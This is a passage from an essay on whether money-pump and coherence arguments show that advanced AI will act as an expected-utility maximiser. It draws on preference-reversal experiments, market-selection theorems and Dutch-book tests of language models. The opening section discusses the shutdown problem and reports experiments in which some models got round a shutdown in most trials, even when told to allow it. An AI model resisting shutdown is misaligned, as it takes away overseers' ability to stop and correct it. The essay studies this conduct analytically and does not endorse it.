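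Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to treating all these goals as equally likely. On that assumption, a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes would have learned nothing about whether to steal an albino one. Real systems generalise better than this, though they can also generalise in ways nobody wanted.

Thorstad also thinks that a request to shut down can change what an agent wants to do. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI system could take an urgent request as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, or care about doing what people ask. He is right that Thornley's theorem excludes this possibility by assuming that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with its shutdown button. But his reply works best for agents that already care about people. The paperclip maker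 would learn from the request only that someone was about to stop it making paperclips.

The evidence on actual systems is mixed. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three models, so confusion about the task may explain much of it. But Yudkowsky expected the more worrying reasons for resistance to appear only in much more intelligent systems, so these results don't count strongly against him.

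In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) locate the important gaps, the pairs of options that can't be compared, in people's preferences rather than the agent's. Developers often ask people which of two answers from a language model is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone forced to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. A machine that learns from these choices may infer that the person is irrational, and then have less reason to defer to them.

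Benavoli and colleagues propose that an agent should give obeying a shutdown instruction absolute priority over every other task. This violates continuity rather than completeness, and Gustafsson calls his argument for continuity only "almost" a money pump. But if every action carried some tiny risk of disobeying a shutdown instruction, the agent would care only about minimising that risk and would never do its other tasks.

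Thornley's agents are also likely to perform somewhat worse. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press a button to delay shutdown and collect one worth 4. An agent trained in the ordinary way gets 4 every time, while a perfectly neutral one gets 3 on average. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average only 51. Thorstad considers this a large loss to accept for protection against a danger that he thinks others have not yet shown to be likely.

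Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful, and in most jobs an agent has no need to decide how long it will run. But where running longer does help, there will be pressure to close the gap in the agent's preferences even if no trader exploits it. When the agent collects the smaller coin, it loses nothing by its own preferences, but its owner is worse off and can retrain it.

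## Do losses make people's preferences more coherent, or better?

Many people price gambles in a way that a trader could exploit. For example, psychologists have used two gambles that are worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. The first has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The second has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. When people can play only one, many choose the first, which is safer. But when they are asked what each gamble is worth to them, many of the same people put a higher price on the second. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

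Suppose a woman prices the long shot at $5 and the safer gamble at $3, meaning that she values each gamble as much as its price. If her preferences were transitive, she would choose the long shot, but she chooses the safer gamble.

Lichtenstein and Slovic first reported this pattern in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). When people played for real money, 32 per cent of their choices conflicted with their prices in this way, and only 5 per cent in the opposite way. Carelessness would probably have produced more equal numbers. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, but not far enough. A $16 prize therefore inflates the price of the long shot much more than a $4 prize inflates the price of the safer gamble. People choosing between the two gambles don't have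 to name a price, so the size of the prize influences them less.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit the psychologists' work. They checked, for instance, whether people had too little at stake or were naming high prices out of a habit of haggling. The reversals remained, and among people who played for real money, about 70 per cent of the choices of a safer gamble conflicted with the prices they had named.

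Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, reviews the later experiments and concludes that truly cyclic choices play only a minor part in preference reversals. People seem to reverse mainly because they weigh prizes and chances differently when they choose than when they set prices. So the woman has one disposition when she chooses and another when she sets prices. There may be no further fact about which gamble she prefers, and so no fixed preference that she misreports on one of the two occasions.

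Similar conflicts occur in more serious matters. In a study in Israel, Amos Tversky and colleagues asked people to compare two road-safety programmes. Each year, one would cost $55 million and leave 500 deaths, and the other would cost $12 million and leave 570. In a straight choice, 67 per cent of people picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same figures with one cost missing, and had to fill in the cost that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent preferred the programme that saved more lives. A government could become consistent by always spending the extra $43 million or by never spending it, but never spending it would mean 70 more deaths a year.

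### What people do when someone exploits them

In 1985, Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien published an experiment in which they exploited such reversals for real money. As Braga describes it, each person started with $7, chose between the gambles in six pairs and priced every gamble, then did both tasks again. In one group, the experimenters exploited every reversal at the end of the first run. If someone had chosen the safer gamble but priced it at $3 and the long shot at $5, they sold her the long shot for $5, swapped it for the safer gamble, and bought that back for $3, leaving her with no gamble and $2 less. The experimenters had told participants that they might make any trades that fitted participants' answers, but hadn't told them about this scheme.

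The table shows how often people reversed their preferences and by how much. The price gap is the difference between the two prices in a reversal, which is also the amount the experimenters could take.

| Group | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average price gap, first run | Average price gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exploited | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
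| Exploited | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Reversals fell by about a third among the people who lost money and by about a tenth among the others, so the losses seem to have had some effect. But the group that lost money started with more reversals and finished at nearly the same level as the other group, so part of its drop may be due to chance. After losing money on every reversal in the first run, people in that group still reversed on more than a quarter of the pairs.

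Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu got a much stronger result in 1990 with a simpler design. They gave 83 people one pair of gambles at a time. If someone's choice conflicted with their prices (a preference reversal), the experimenters immediately took money from them and asked about the same pair again, repeating this until the answers were consistent. Twenty-nine people reversed on the first pair, and they stopped reversing after an average of 1.7 rounds of losses. Sixteen people reversed on the second pair and 7 on the third. Of the 40 people who had lost money on a reversal before the third pair, only one reversed on it, compared with six of the other 43.

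So people can learn consistency quickly when the losses are immediate and obvious, but it is less clear what else these participants learned. Braga points out that nobody in this experiment played the gambles, so how people felt about them made no difference to their earnings. A participant could have avoided every loss by always choosing the first gamble in a pair and naming a higher price for it, even if they would rather have played the other one.

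Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that the lesson carried over to decisions outside any market, even when the choices were hypothetical and the prizes were experiences of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. People became consistent mainly by lowering their prices for long shots. Cherry and Shogren later got the same effects by explaining money pumps with made-up examples, without taking anyone's money. People also later valued other long shots less, even when they didn't have to compare them with a safer gamble.

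If Lichtenstein and Slovic are right that the prizes inflate people's prices, the lower prices are probably closer to what people want, and the experience has done them some good. But this conclusion depends on a theory about how people set prices, and the losses alone don't support it. Someone who raised their price for the safer gamble, or began to choose long shots, would also have avoided the losses. Valuing long shots less in general could also do harm, for example by leading someone to turn down a treatment with a small chance of curing them.

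Most people will never have lessons like these. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, say people usually meet open money pumps only in confidence tricks. They think people protect themselves mostly by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers on the doorstep, rather than by making their preferences consistent. Professional traders exploit inconsistent prices in financial markets, but ordinary shoppers feel the effects only indirectly.

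An inconsistent price can cost people money even if nobody tries to exploit it. In many of these experiments, the experimenter draws an offer at random, and the owner of a gamble sells if the offer is at least as high as her stated price. If the long shot is worth $3.50 to her but she says $5, an offer of $4 leaves her with a gamble she would rather have sold. Glenn Harrison estimated that inconsistent answers in one such experiment cost people about 0.6 cents per decision, or about 12 cents for a decision that the experimenter carried out. Braga argues that the true cost may be several times higher, because Harrison couldn't observe what the gambles were worth to people, but even 50 cents would be a weak incentive to examine one's preferences.

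### Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?

People might learn consistency more gently by trading the same thing repeatedly in a market. Plott suggested in 1996 that people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them, so their mistakes fade with experience. Some good evidence supports this. People commonly ask much more for something they own than they would pay to get it. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2011) gave people trading experience as part of an experiment, instead of just comparing experienced traders with novices, and found that experience alone can remove this gap. List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, also report considerable evidence that markets make people more rational.

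For preference reversals, the case for Plott's view rested largely on an experiment by James Cox and Grether. Groups of five people took part in auctions. Each person named a price for selling a gamble, and whoever named the lowest price sold the gamble at the second-lowest price. At first, 75 per cent of the choices of the safer gamble conflicted with the prices. After five auctions of each gamble, this had fallen to 28 per cent. Conflicts in the opposite direction had become about as common, roughly as random mistakes would produce.

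Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, proposed another explanation, which they called shaping. People who aren't sure what something is worth to them may move towards the market price, even if it contains no relevant information. Suppose five people ask $3, $4, $6, $8 and $9 for a long-shot gamble. The market price is then $4, below the middle asking price of $6. If everyone moves towards $4 in the next round, the average asking price falls. Asking prices for safer gambles change less because they are closer together to begin with. The reversals can therefore disappear without anyone discovering what they prefer.

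Loomes and his colleagues tested this idea on the gap between buying and selling prices, and found direct evidence that people moved towards the prices they had seen. To avoid the downward pull, they used auctions in which the middle valuation set the price. In their 2007 experiment, they ran such auctions with 175 students, who bought and sold two gambles for six rounds each. One offered a 19 per cent chance of £18 and the other an 81 per cent chance of £4. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank, as Plott would have predicted, but preference reversals mostly persisted. Judged by selling prices, 49 people made the usual reversal in the first round and 42 in the last, while the number who made the opposite reversal rose from 10 to 19. Judged by buying prices, the figures hardly changed.

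Part of the reason may be that only some mistakes lose people money in a market. Suppose a gamble is worth £4 to a bidder but she bids £6. If the price turns out to be £5, she pays more than the gamble is worth to her and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is £3 she buys the gamble, and if it is £7 she doesn't, just as if she had bid £4, so neither result shows her that £6 was too much. Even if markets worked exactly as Plott hoped, they would correct the people whose mistakes affected their trades and could leave everyone else's valuations unchanged.

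Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, looked for shaping with an unpleasant drink of equal parts vinegar and Lucozade, an energy drink. Two hundred students each tasted it and then, in small groups, stated how much they would need to be paid to drink more. Tufano assigned students to groups at random, so the groups should have asked for roughly the same amounts, and at first they did. The group a person belonged to explained 17 per cent of the variation in what people asked for in the first round, and 57 per cent in the sixth. The groups wouldn't have drifted apart like this if the students had simply been discovering their own tastes.

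Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, conclude that people have some underlying preferences, but that irrelevant prices can change their valuations for a long time. In their study, 204 students each took part in several auctions. In one, the researchers influenced what people expected the price to be before any trading took place. In another, they showed some people prices so high or so low that mistakes in their valuations would cost them nothing. In both cases, people's valuations moved towards the uninformative prices. Restoring normal trading, in which mistakes could be costly, sometimes weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

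Experience can also overcorrect people's preferences. *Market experience eliminates some anomalies* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) reports two repeated-auction experiments in which moderate trading removed the usual preference reversals, but further trading produced the opposite anomaly. There was little sign that people were following prices, which conflicts with Tufano's result, but strong evidence that they reduced their bids after bad outcomes. Even a very good long shot loses most of the time, so one loss is weak evidence that it was overpriced. But someone who lowers her bid after every loss will eventually bid less for the long shot than her own choices imply it is worth to her.

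### A shopper and a bird

People's purchases are a better guide than their gambles to how much a trader could take from them, because most people spend more of their lives shopping than gambling. Suppose bread costs £1 and cheese £2 one week, and a shopper buys one loaf and two cheeses for £5. She could have bought two loaves and one cheese for £4, so she seems to prefer the basket she chose. The next week the prices swap, and she buys two loaves and one cheese for £5, although the first week's basket now costs only £4. Her purchases therefore suggest that she prefers each basket to the other.

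A trader who knew this in advance could sell her the first basket from his larder in the first week for £5, the price she would have paid in the shop. He could then buy the other basket for £4, sell it to her for £5 in the second week, and buy the first basket again for £4. He would end up with the same food he started with and £2, or 20 per cent, of the £10 she spent.

In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011), Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum applied this idea to two years of supermarket purchases by 494 American households. Most households made some purchases that were inconsistent in this way, but the amounts were usually small. On average, the imaginary trader could have taken about 6 per cent of what a household spent on the purchases involved.

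Even this probably overstates the danger. A family that buys more cheese because guests are coming looks inconsistent in the data, but a trader could not rely on it to repeat the pattern. To profit, he would also have to know the household's purchases in advance, stock the food and sell it at shop prices without any costs of his own. Nobody took the 6 per cent from these families, and it seems unlikely that anyone could.

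Gray jays can make inconsistent choices about food. We might expect natural selection to remove such choices, since a wasted meal can matter more to an animal than a few pennies do to a shopper. But in 2001, the biologist Thomas Waite published an experiment with these North American birds, which store food for the winter. He placed raisins inside tubes, with one raisin close to the entrance, two further in or three further still. The jays preferred one raisin to two and two to three, but they didn't prefer one to three, although transitivity would require it.

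An animal can sometimes gain from making intransitive choices. In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014), John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston showed that an animal gathering food at the highest possible rate can choose this way, because the food in front of it is a clue to what will be available next. A bird might take a small item first if a bigger one will probably still be there afterwards, but take the bigger one at once if it may disappear. The value of an item therefore depends on what is available with it. The bird resembles Broome's Maurice, whose apparent cycle of preferences disappeared once staying at home counted as a different option depending on the alternative.

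This model shows that natural selection could favour such choices, but not that it did so in Waite's jays, since his experiment didn't measure whether the birds ate better or raised more young as a result. The model is still a reason to be careful about calling an animal's choices mistakes. An experimenter who ran a money pump on such a bird might be exploiting a rule that helps it in the forest, and a bird that learned to be consistent in the laboratory could end up with less food in the wild.

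### Which traders survive in a market?

Losses can also change a population even when no individual changes. If some traders keep losing money to others, they will eventually own very little, and the winners' beliefs and preferences will determine prices. Economists such as Milton Friedman used this idea to defend the assumption that markets behave as if traders were rational. Alvaro Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000) and Lawrence Blume and David Easley's *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) work out when the idea is correct.

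Their main result concerns complete markets, in which people can buy a claim that pays out only if a particular event happens, for every event that matters. Traders decide how much to save as well as what to bet on. A trader survives if her consumption doesn't dwindle to nothing in the long run. In the simplest case, the true chances are the same in every period and each trader's beliefs are fixed. Let p be the true probability of each outcome, q the probability that a trader gives it, and β her discount factor, which is the weight she gives to the next period compared with this one. Her survival depends on

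s = ln β − I, where I = Σ p ln(p/q)

The sum I runs over all outcomes and is called the relative entropy of her beliefs. It is zero if her beliefs are exactly right and grows as they get worse. Any trader whose s is lower than someone else's will vanish.

A trader's attitude to risk doesn't appear in this formula, which is surprising, since one might expect reckless traders to go broke. The reason is that in a complete market, people trade until they have no exchanges left that would benefit both sides. For any two traders, this implies that

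u₁′(c₁) / u₂′(c₂) = K × (β₂/β₁)ᵗ × (Q₂/Q₁)

Here c is what each trader consumes after t periods, u′ is the extra utility she would get from consuming a little more, Q is the probability she originally gave to everything that has happened since, and K is a constant fixed at the start. If the second trader has the higher s, the right-hand side grows without limit. Her consumption can't exceed the total amount of goods, so u₂′ can't fall to zero. So u₁′ must grow without limit, which happens only if the first trader's consumption shrinks towards nothing. Attitudes to risk affect how much the first trader consumes at each point, but they don't prevent this decline.

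The argument needs several conditions besides complete markets. The total amount of goods must neither grow without limit nor shrink to nothing. Every trader must maximise her expected discounted utility and dislike risk at least a little, and the value she places on extra consumption must rise without limit as her consumption approaches zero. She must also assign some probability to everything that can happen.

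All these traders therefore have coherent preferences from the start. The theorem compares them by their beliefs and patience, so it doesn't show that a market would eliminate someone with cyclic preferences.

An example with logarithmic utility shows the size of the effect. A trader with this utility saves a share β of her wealth each period and divides her savings among the possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities she gives them. Suppose Anna and Ben start out equally rich, are equally patient, and bet on a fair coin each period. Anna knows that the chance of heads is 0.5 and puts half her savings on each side, while Ben thinks it is 0.6 and puts 60 per cent of his on heads.

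When the coin lands heads, Ben's wealth compared with Anna's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. When it lands tails, it is multiplied by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. One head and one tail together make 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so Ben falls behind by 4 per cent. After 200 tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails, he has 0.96¹⁰⁰ of Anna's wealth, which means that she is about 59 times as rich. The formula gives the same answer, since the cost of his mistake in each period is

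0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

and e raised to the power of 200 × 0.0204 is about 59.

The process may be slow. Ben's relative wealth takes 34 tosses on average to halve, so if they bet once a year, he could stay wrong for most of his life without being driven out of the market. He could also avoid being driven out by recording the tosses and correcting his belief, as the forecaster did with the rain. And selection depends only on how traders do relative to one another. If everyone else thought the chance of heads was 0.7, Ben would get rich even though his own belief was wrong.

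Now suppose Carl knows that the coin is fair but is less patient than Anna. His discount factor is 0.97 and hers is 0.99. He saves 97 per cent of his wealth in each period while she saves 99 per cent, which costs him

ln(0.99/0.97) ≈ 0.0204

per period compared with her. This is the same as the cost of Ben's mistake, and after 200 periods Anna is again 59 times as rich. But Carl hasn't made a mistake. He wanted to enjoy more of his money early, and he did so. He can look back on his whole life without regretting a single trade.

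So this kind of selection acts on preferences as well as beliefs, but it favours patience rather than goodness. Suppose Dora is as patient and accurate as Anna, and they start with the same wealth. Anna spends her money on a hospital, and Dora spends hers on a gang that terrorises the neighbours. Dora avoids the losses that ruined Ben and Carl. If she and Anna have the same utility function over the money they spend, they will stay equally rich for ever, unless someone outside the market, such as the police, stops Dora.

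An urgent good purpose can even be a disadvantage. If Anna's hospital faces an epidemic and she spends 3 per cent of her wealth each period instead of 1 per cent, she will fall behind Dora just as Carl fell behind her. She may be right to spend more, since the patients need treatment now, but in the long run the gang will have much more money than the hospital.

Even the pressure towards accurate beliefs can fail when markets are incomplete. Suppose Emma and Frank can save money but can't bet on the harvest or insure against a bad one. Emma correctly thinks that one harvest in ten will fail. Frank thinks that three in ten will, so he saves more and ends up richer because of his mistake. In a complete market, Emma could have sold him insurance at a price that reflected his overestimate of the risk, and she would usually have kept the premium without paying a claim.

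Blume and Easley give examples of incomplete markets in which traders with mistaken beliefs save so much more that they drive out traders with accurate ones. Attitudes to risk also matter, because they affect how much people save against the dangers they expect. All real markets are incomplete to some extent, since people can't insure against or bet on most of what may happen to them, so wealth is a poor guide to whose beliefs are right.

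## Where would an AI system meet pressure towards coherence?

Grace lists three ways in which losses from incoherence could change an AI system. The system might reform its own preferences, its makers might train the incoherence out of it, or more coherent systems might outcompete it. None of these requires anyone to know about money pumps, since people and programs can respond to a loss without a theorem that explains it. Each kind of pressure depends on different conditions, so a system could easily face one kind without the others.

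### A system that examines itself

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving AI systems of any design would tend to clarify their goals, express them as utility functions and act more and more like the rational agents of economic theory. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them.

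When a system rewrites its own program, the change affects everything it does from then on. A better algorithm will help it permanently, but a change that accidentally alters its goals could be disastrous by its present standards. Omohundro imagines a book-loving system that acquires the goal of burning books. To avoid such accidents, a system needs a precise specification of its goals before it changes anything. For example, a chess machine that also cares about draughts needs to work out how much a game of one is worth compared with a game of the other, which a utility function would specify.

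A system that examined itself closely would presumably find any cycles in its preferences. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a lecture transcript, describes someone with circular preferences among three cities, who wastes time and energy driving from one to the next. Omohundro points out that business rivals and natural selection put pressure only on flaws that some competitor is already exploiting. A self-improving system could look for all its flaws in advance, including those that no competitor has discovered.

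But Omohundro expects a system to remove a flaw only if doing so doesn't take too many resources, so many flaws may remain. An agent that is very unlikely to meet a trader who could exploit the cycle in its preferences loses almost nothing by keeping it, and even a brief search of its own program would probably use more resources than removing the cycle would save.

*AI prediction case study 5* objects that the expected utility theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI system will want to become an expected utility maximiser. At most, the possibility of exploitation gives the system a reason to change, which it may not notice or be able to act on. Bales is unsure whether to expect AI systems to rewrite themselves. He thinks they are more likely to help build other systems, for instance by generating training data. A system with cyclic preferences may have reason to pass them on.

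### Will advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Bales's main target is a broader argument, which concludes that advanced AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility. He sets out two premises for this conclusion, and a third that would make it useful:

1. If an agent violates any of the four axioms, someone can offer it a series of trades that leads to a sure loss.
2. Advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.
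3. Knowing that an AI system acts as if it maximised expected utility helps us to predict what it will do.

Bales rejects all three arguments. The first fails because nobody has found a money pump for continuity, and the third fails because Shah had shown that any behaviour fits some utility function. Bales thinks we could rescue the third by learning what kinds of utility function AI systems are likely to have, but then most of our predictions may come from what we know about their goals.

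The second premise, about pressure, has a reasonable argument behind it. Developers will work hard to make their systems competent. They will keep and improve the ones that do well and abandon the rest, and AI will help with the work. If exploitable preferences make a system less competent, this effort should tend to remove them. Bales accepts that it will make systems less exploitable than they would otherwise be, but he doubts that it will make them immune to exploitation.

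Companies also face strong pressure to decide well, and many of their boards decide by majority vote. Suppose a board has three directors. Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The board therefore has cyclic preferences, although each director's ranking is consistent. Democracies can cycle similarly as governments change. Yet companies keep their boards and many countries remain democracies, presumably because these cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

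Greater intelligence might even make consistency harder. An agent that notices finer differences can have preferences about more things, so it has more chances to contradict itself. With ten options it has 45 pairs to compare, and with a hundred it has 4,950. Bales mentions evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, though he doesn't consider this decisive.

Exact consistency also takes a lot of computation. Suppose a system describes the world by 50 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a road is open or a shop has milk, which can combine in about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ (2⁵⁰) ways. If every combination matters to it differently and it can consider a billion of them a second, it needs 13 days to calculate the expected utility of a single option. With 100 facts, it would need far longer than the age of the universe. A system that only acts as if it had done this calculation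 still has to find the answer somehow. Bales doesn't think this makes coherence impossible, because a system could use a coarser description of the world or an approximate method. But a coarser description leaves out things that may matter, and an approximation leaves some inconsistencies in place.

Developers could also spend the same effort on something more useful, such as teaching a system that trades shares about companies. Such a system probably loses far more through ignorance of the market than through cycles in its preferences. Bales concludes that pressure will push advanced AI closer to being unexploitable, especially in situations it often meets or where exploitation is a serious risk. It might, for example, learn to resist the tricks humans can play on it while keeping its other inconsistencies.

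A system can also avoid losses without becoming more coherent. Suppose a company's purchasing program has cyclic preferences among three suppliers, and each change of supplier costs £100. The company could bar the program from returning to a supplier it has left in the past year, or have a manager approve every change. Either would stop the losses after one or two rounds of the cycle, and both are much simpler than finding and repairing the cyclic preferences.

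The rule about suppliers changes some of the program's choices, but not the internal states that produce the cycle. The manager's veto changes neither, and the program would resume the cycle if he left.

### What training penalises

Makers will train incoherence out of a system only if it harms them or their customers and they can detect it. Grace notes that the owner of the gym assistant has much the same reason as the assistant to stop it from wasting his money. He can see the waste on his bill, but much of the training of language models scores one answer at a time, so a contradiction between two answers isn't penalized unless somebody compares them.

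In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) looked for such contradictions in the forecasts of 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model the daily returns of an unnamed company's shares over the previous 60 trading days. They then asked for the probability that the next day would bring a large fall, a small fall, a small rise or a large rise, where "large" meant at least about one standard deviation. They also asked about combinations of these outcomes, such as a rise of either size, which made 14 questions in all. They asked each question in a separate session so that the model couldn't see its other answers. They repeated this for 100 pairs of company and date.

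They then calculated which set of bets would guarantee a bookmaker the largest profit against the model's answers. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall and 0.3833 to a small rise, but 0.8167 to one or the other. Using tickets that each pay 1 if they win, a bookmaker could buy one on each of the first two outcomes for 0.7833 in total and sell one on the combination for 0.8167. Whatever the shares did, his winnings and payments would cancel out, and he would keep 0.0334, or about 0.011 for each of the three units staked. By the same measure, the woman who gave 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain would lose 0.10 per unit.

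The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. But the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean exact agreement.

This correlation doesn't show that coherence made the models more accurate, since better training could have improved both. Some models may also have seen the actual share prices in their training data, which would make them seem better at forecasting than they are. None of these models became coherent through losses, because nobody was betting against them. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly coherent.

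Further tests on GPT-OSS-120B help to explain where the contradictions come from. They almost disappeared when the researchers gave the model all 14 questions at once instead of one by one. They became much worse when the person asking mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent, and even a remark about having had coffee that morning increased them. Random variation wasn't the main cause, since 95 per cent of the answers were the same all five times the researchers asked. An ordinary user asks one question and reads one answer, so she doesn't see the contradictions and can't complain about them.

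Training can still reduce contradictions without targeting them directly. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work by Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model according to how its forecasts turned out. This made the forecasts less exploitable, although the reward did not directly depend on consistency. Correct probabilities are consistent with one another, so forecasts that move closer to them will tend to become more consistent too. Rewarding behaviour may likewise make a model's preferences more consistent, but those preferences will tend to match whatever was rewarded.

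### Perfect prediction and inconsistent answers

Language models first learn to predict the next word in existing texts. Dragonevskiy (2026) argues in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that a model could do this perfectly and still be open to a Dutch book.

Suppose half the authors who mention a town's bridge say it was built before 1600, and the other half deny it. The first group write formally 80 per cent of the time and the second group 20 per cent of the time. A formal text about the bridge therefore has a 0.8 probability of coming from the first group, and an informal text 0.2, so a model predicts best by giving the early date those probabilities. If the model answers questions in the same way, a bookmaker can ask informally and buy a ticket on the early date for 0.20, then ask formally and sell it back for 0.80, making 0.60 however old the bridge is.

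In general, if one group writes formally in (1 + ρ)/2 of its texts and the other in (1 − ρ)/2, he keeps ρ. More data or a bigger model won't help, because the model is already accurate about the texts. It may also be perfectly coherent within each style.

Dragonevskiy accepts that the model is right to treat style as evidence when its task is to predict what an author will write. But when someone asks about the bridge, her chatty style isn't evidence of its age. Training on the next word never compares the answers to the two versions of the question, so it can't penalise the difference. The theorem doesn't cover the further training that companies give their models, which could reduce the problem.

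Dragonevskiy found similar contradictions in small models that had received such training. He asked for each judgement twice, as a yes-or-no question in Russian and as a true-or-false question in English, and compared the answers. The average guaranteed profit was 0.15 per unit staked for a model with 1.5 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and 0.064 for one with 7 billion. The larger model did worst on facts it seemed unsure of, such as which of two mountains is higher.

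He then tried training the smaller model to avoid arbitrage, or guaranteed profit for a bookmaker. While training it on factual questions, he penalised it according to the profit that a bookmaker could guarantee from its answers. The bookmaker could bet on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two formats. In two of the four runs, the model's answers became consistent but useless. It either gave everything a probability of 0.5 or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth.

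In the next experiment, he also scored the statements in these bets against the facts where he knew them. The table compares ten runs of this training with ten runs of training on factual questions alone.

| Measure | Factual practice alone | With both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Typical profit from a statement and its negation | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Average profit from two formats | 0.116 | 0.041 |
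| Accuracy on new factual questions | 83% | 85% |

The penalty for contradictions seems to have helped, because scoring against the facts didn't reduce the profit from two formats when Dragonevskiy used it alone. But two of the ten runs fell short of his standard for stability, and when he moved to the larger model, one run in four lost most of its accuracy. He later got four healthy runs by adjusting the penalty weights. These results need independent confirmation because Dragonevskiy is the sole author, nobody outside has reviewed the work, and most of the test sentences came from the same templates as the training sentences.

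A trainer could penalise inconsistent preferences in a similar way. Andrews suggests giving a model budgets and prices and measuring how far its purchases are from fitting any utility function. The shopper who bought a different basket of bread and cheese each week for £5 could have had the other one for £4 each time. Her purchases stop contradicting each other only if we ignore savings of up to 20 per cent, so her penalty would be 0.2. She could bring it to zero by buying either basket both weeks. Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom in such tests and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function.

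In Dragonevskiy's experiments, known facts usually kept the model's consistent answers close to the truth. A trainer who penalised inconsistent preferences would also need something to keep the model's consistent preferences close to the right ones. A record of facts couldn't show which basket, or which treatment of a town's water supply, the model ought to prefer, so somebody would have to judge.

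### Consistency in place of human graders

Some researchers already use consistency to train models where human judgement is scarce or unreliable. Suppose a developer has thousands of pairs of answers and nobody to say which answer in each pair is better. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) describes a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for labels that are logically consistent and mutually predictable, meaning that the model can guess each label well from the others. Logical consistency rules out, for example, labelling two incompatible answers to a sum as correct. "Coherence" here refers to how well judgements support one another, and doesn't require preferences that satisfy the axioms.

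Wen and colleagues trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without any human labels. On average, it scored about as well as an assistant trained on high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. From these scores, it may look as though consistency alone taught the assistant good values.

But if we swapped "better" and "worse" in every label, the labels would be no less consistent with one another, just as swapping good and harmful outcomes left the water program equally coherent. The search presumably settles on the original labels because the model has learned from human writing what people usually mean by a better answer, and the reversed labels fit badly with that. The search therefore finds a concept the model already has. If a manager judged reports by a private rule, such as having an odd number of paragraphs, the search could not find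 it. And if the model had learned a distorted idea of helpfulness, the search could produce equally consistent labels based on that.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It treats Internal Coherence Maximization, debate and repeated training on a model's own answers as ways to make the model's behaviour as a whole more likely according to the original model. It proves that this improves a model when the original model approximates the process that produced the data well. So these methods can make good use of what a model learned earlier, but they depend on that learning having gone well.

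### Rivals, promises and threats

Competition favours coherence only if incoherence causes losses that affect which systems people keep using. This may happen among programs that trade for money. But a customer who picks the assistant that writes the best code won't notice that another has fewer cycles in its preferences. The theorems about market selection don't show that competition favours coherence, because they compare only traders who are already coherent.

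Grace thinks competition probably pushes systems to be consistent about resources that help them survive. But a system could manage its money consistently and still contradict itself about everything else. She also notes that hundreds of thousands of years of evolution haven't made people coherent, as their choices in Allais's gambles show. This is only weak evidence about machines, which have quickly learned to do some things that took evolution far longer and may be easier to repair.

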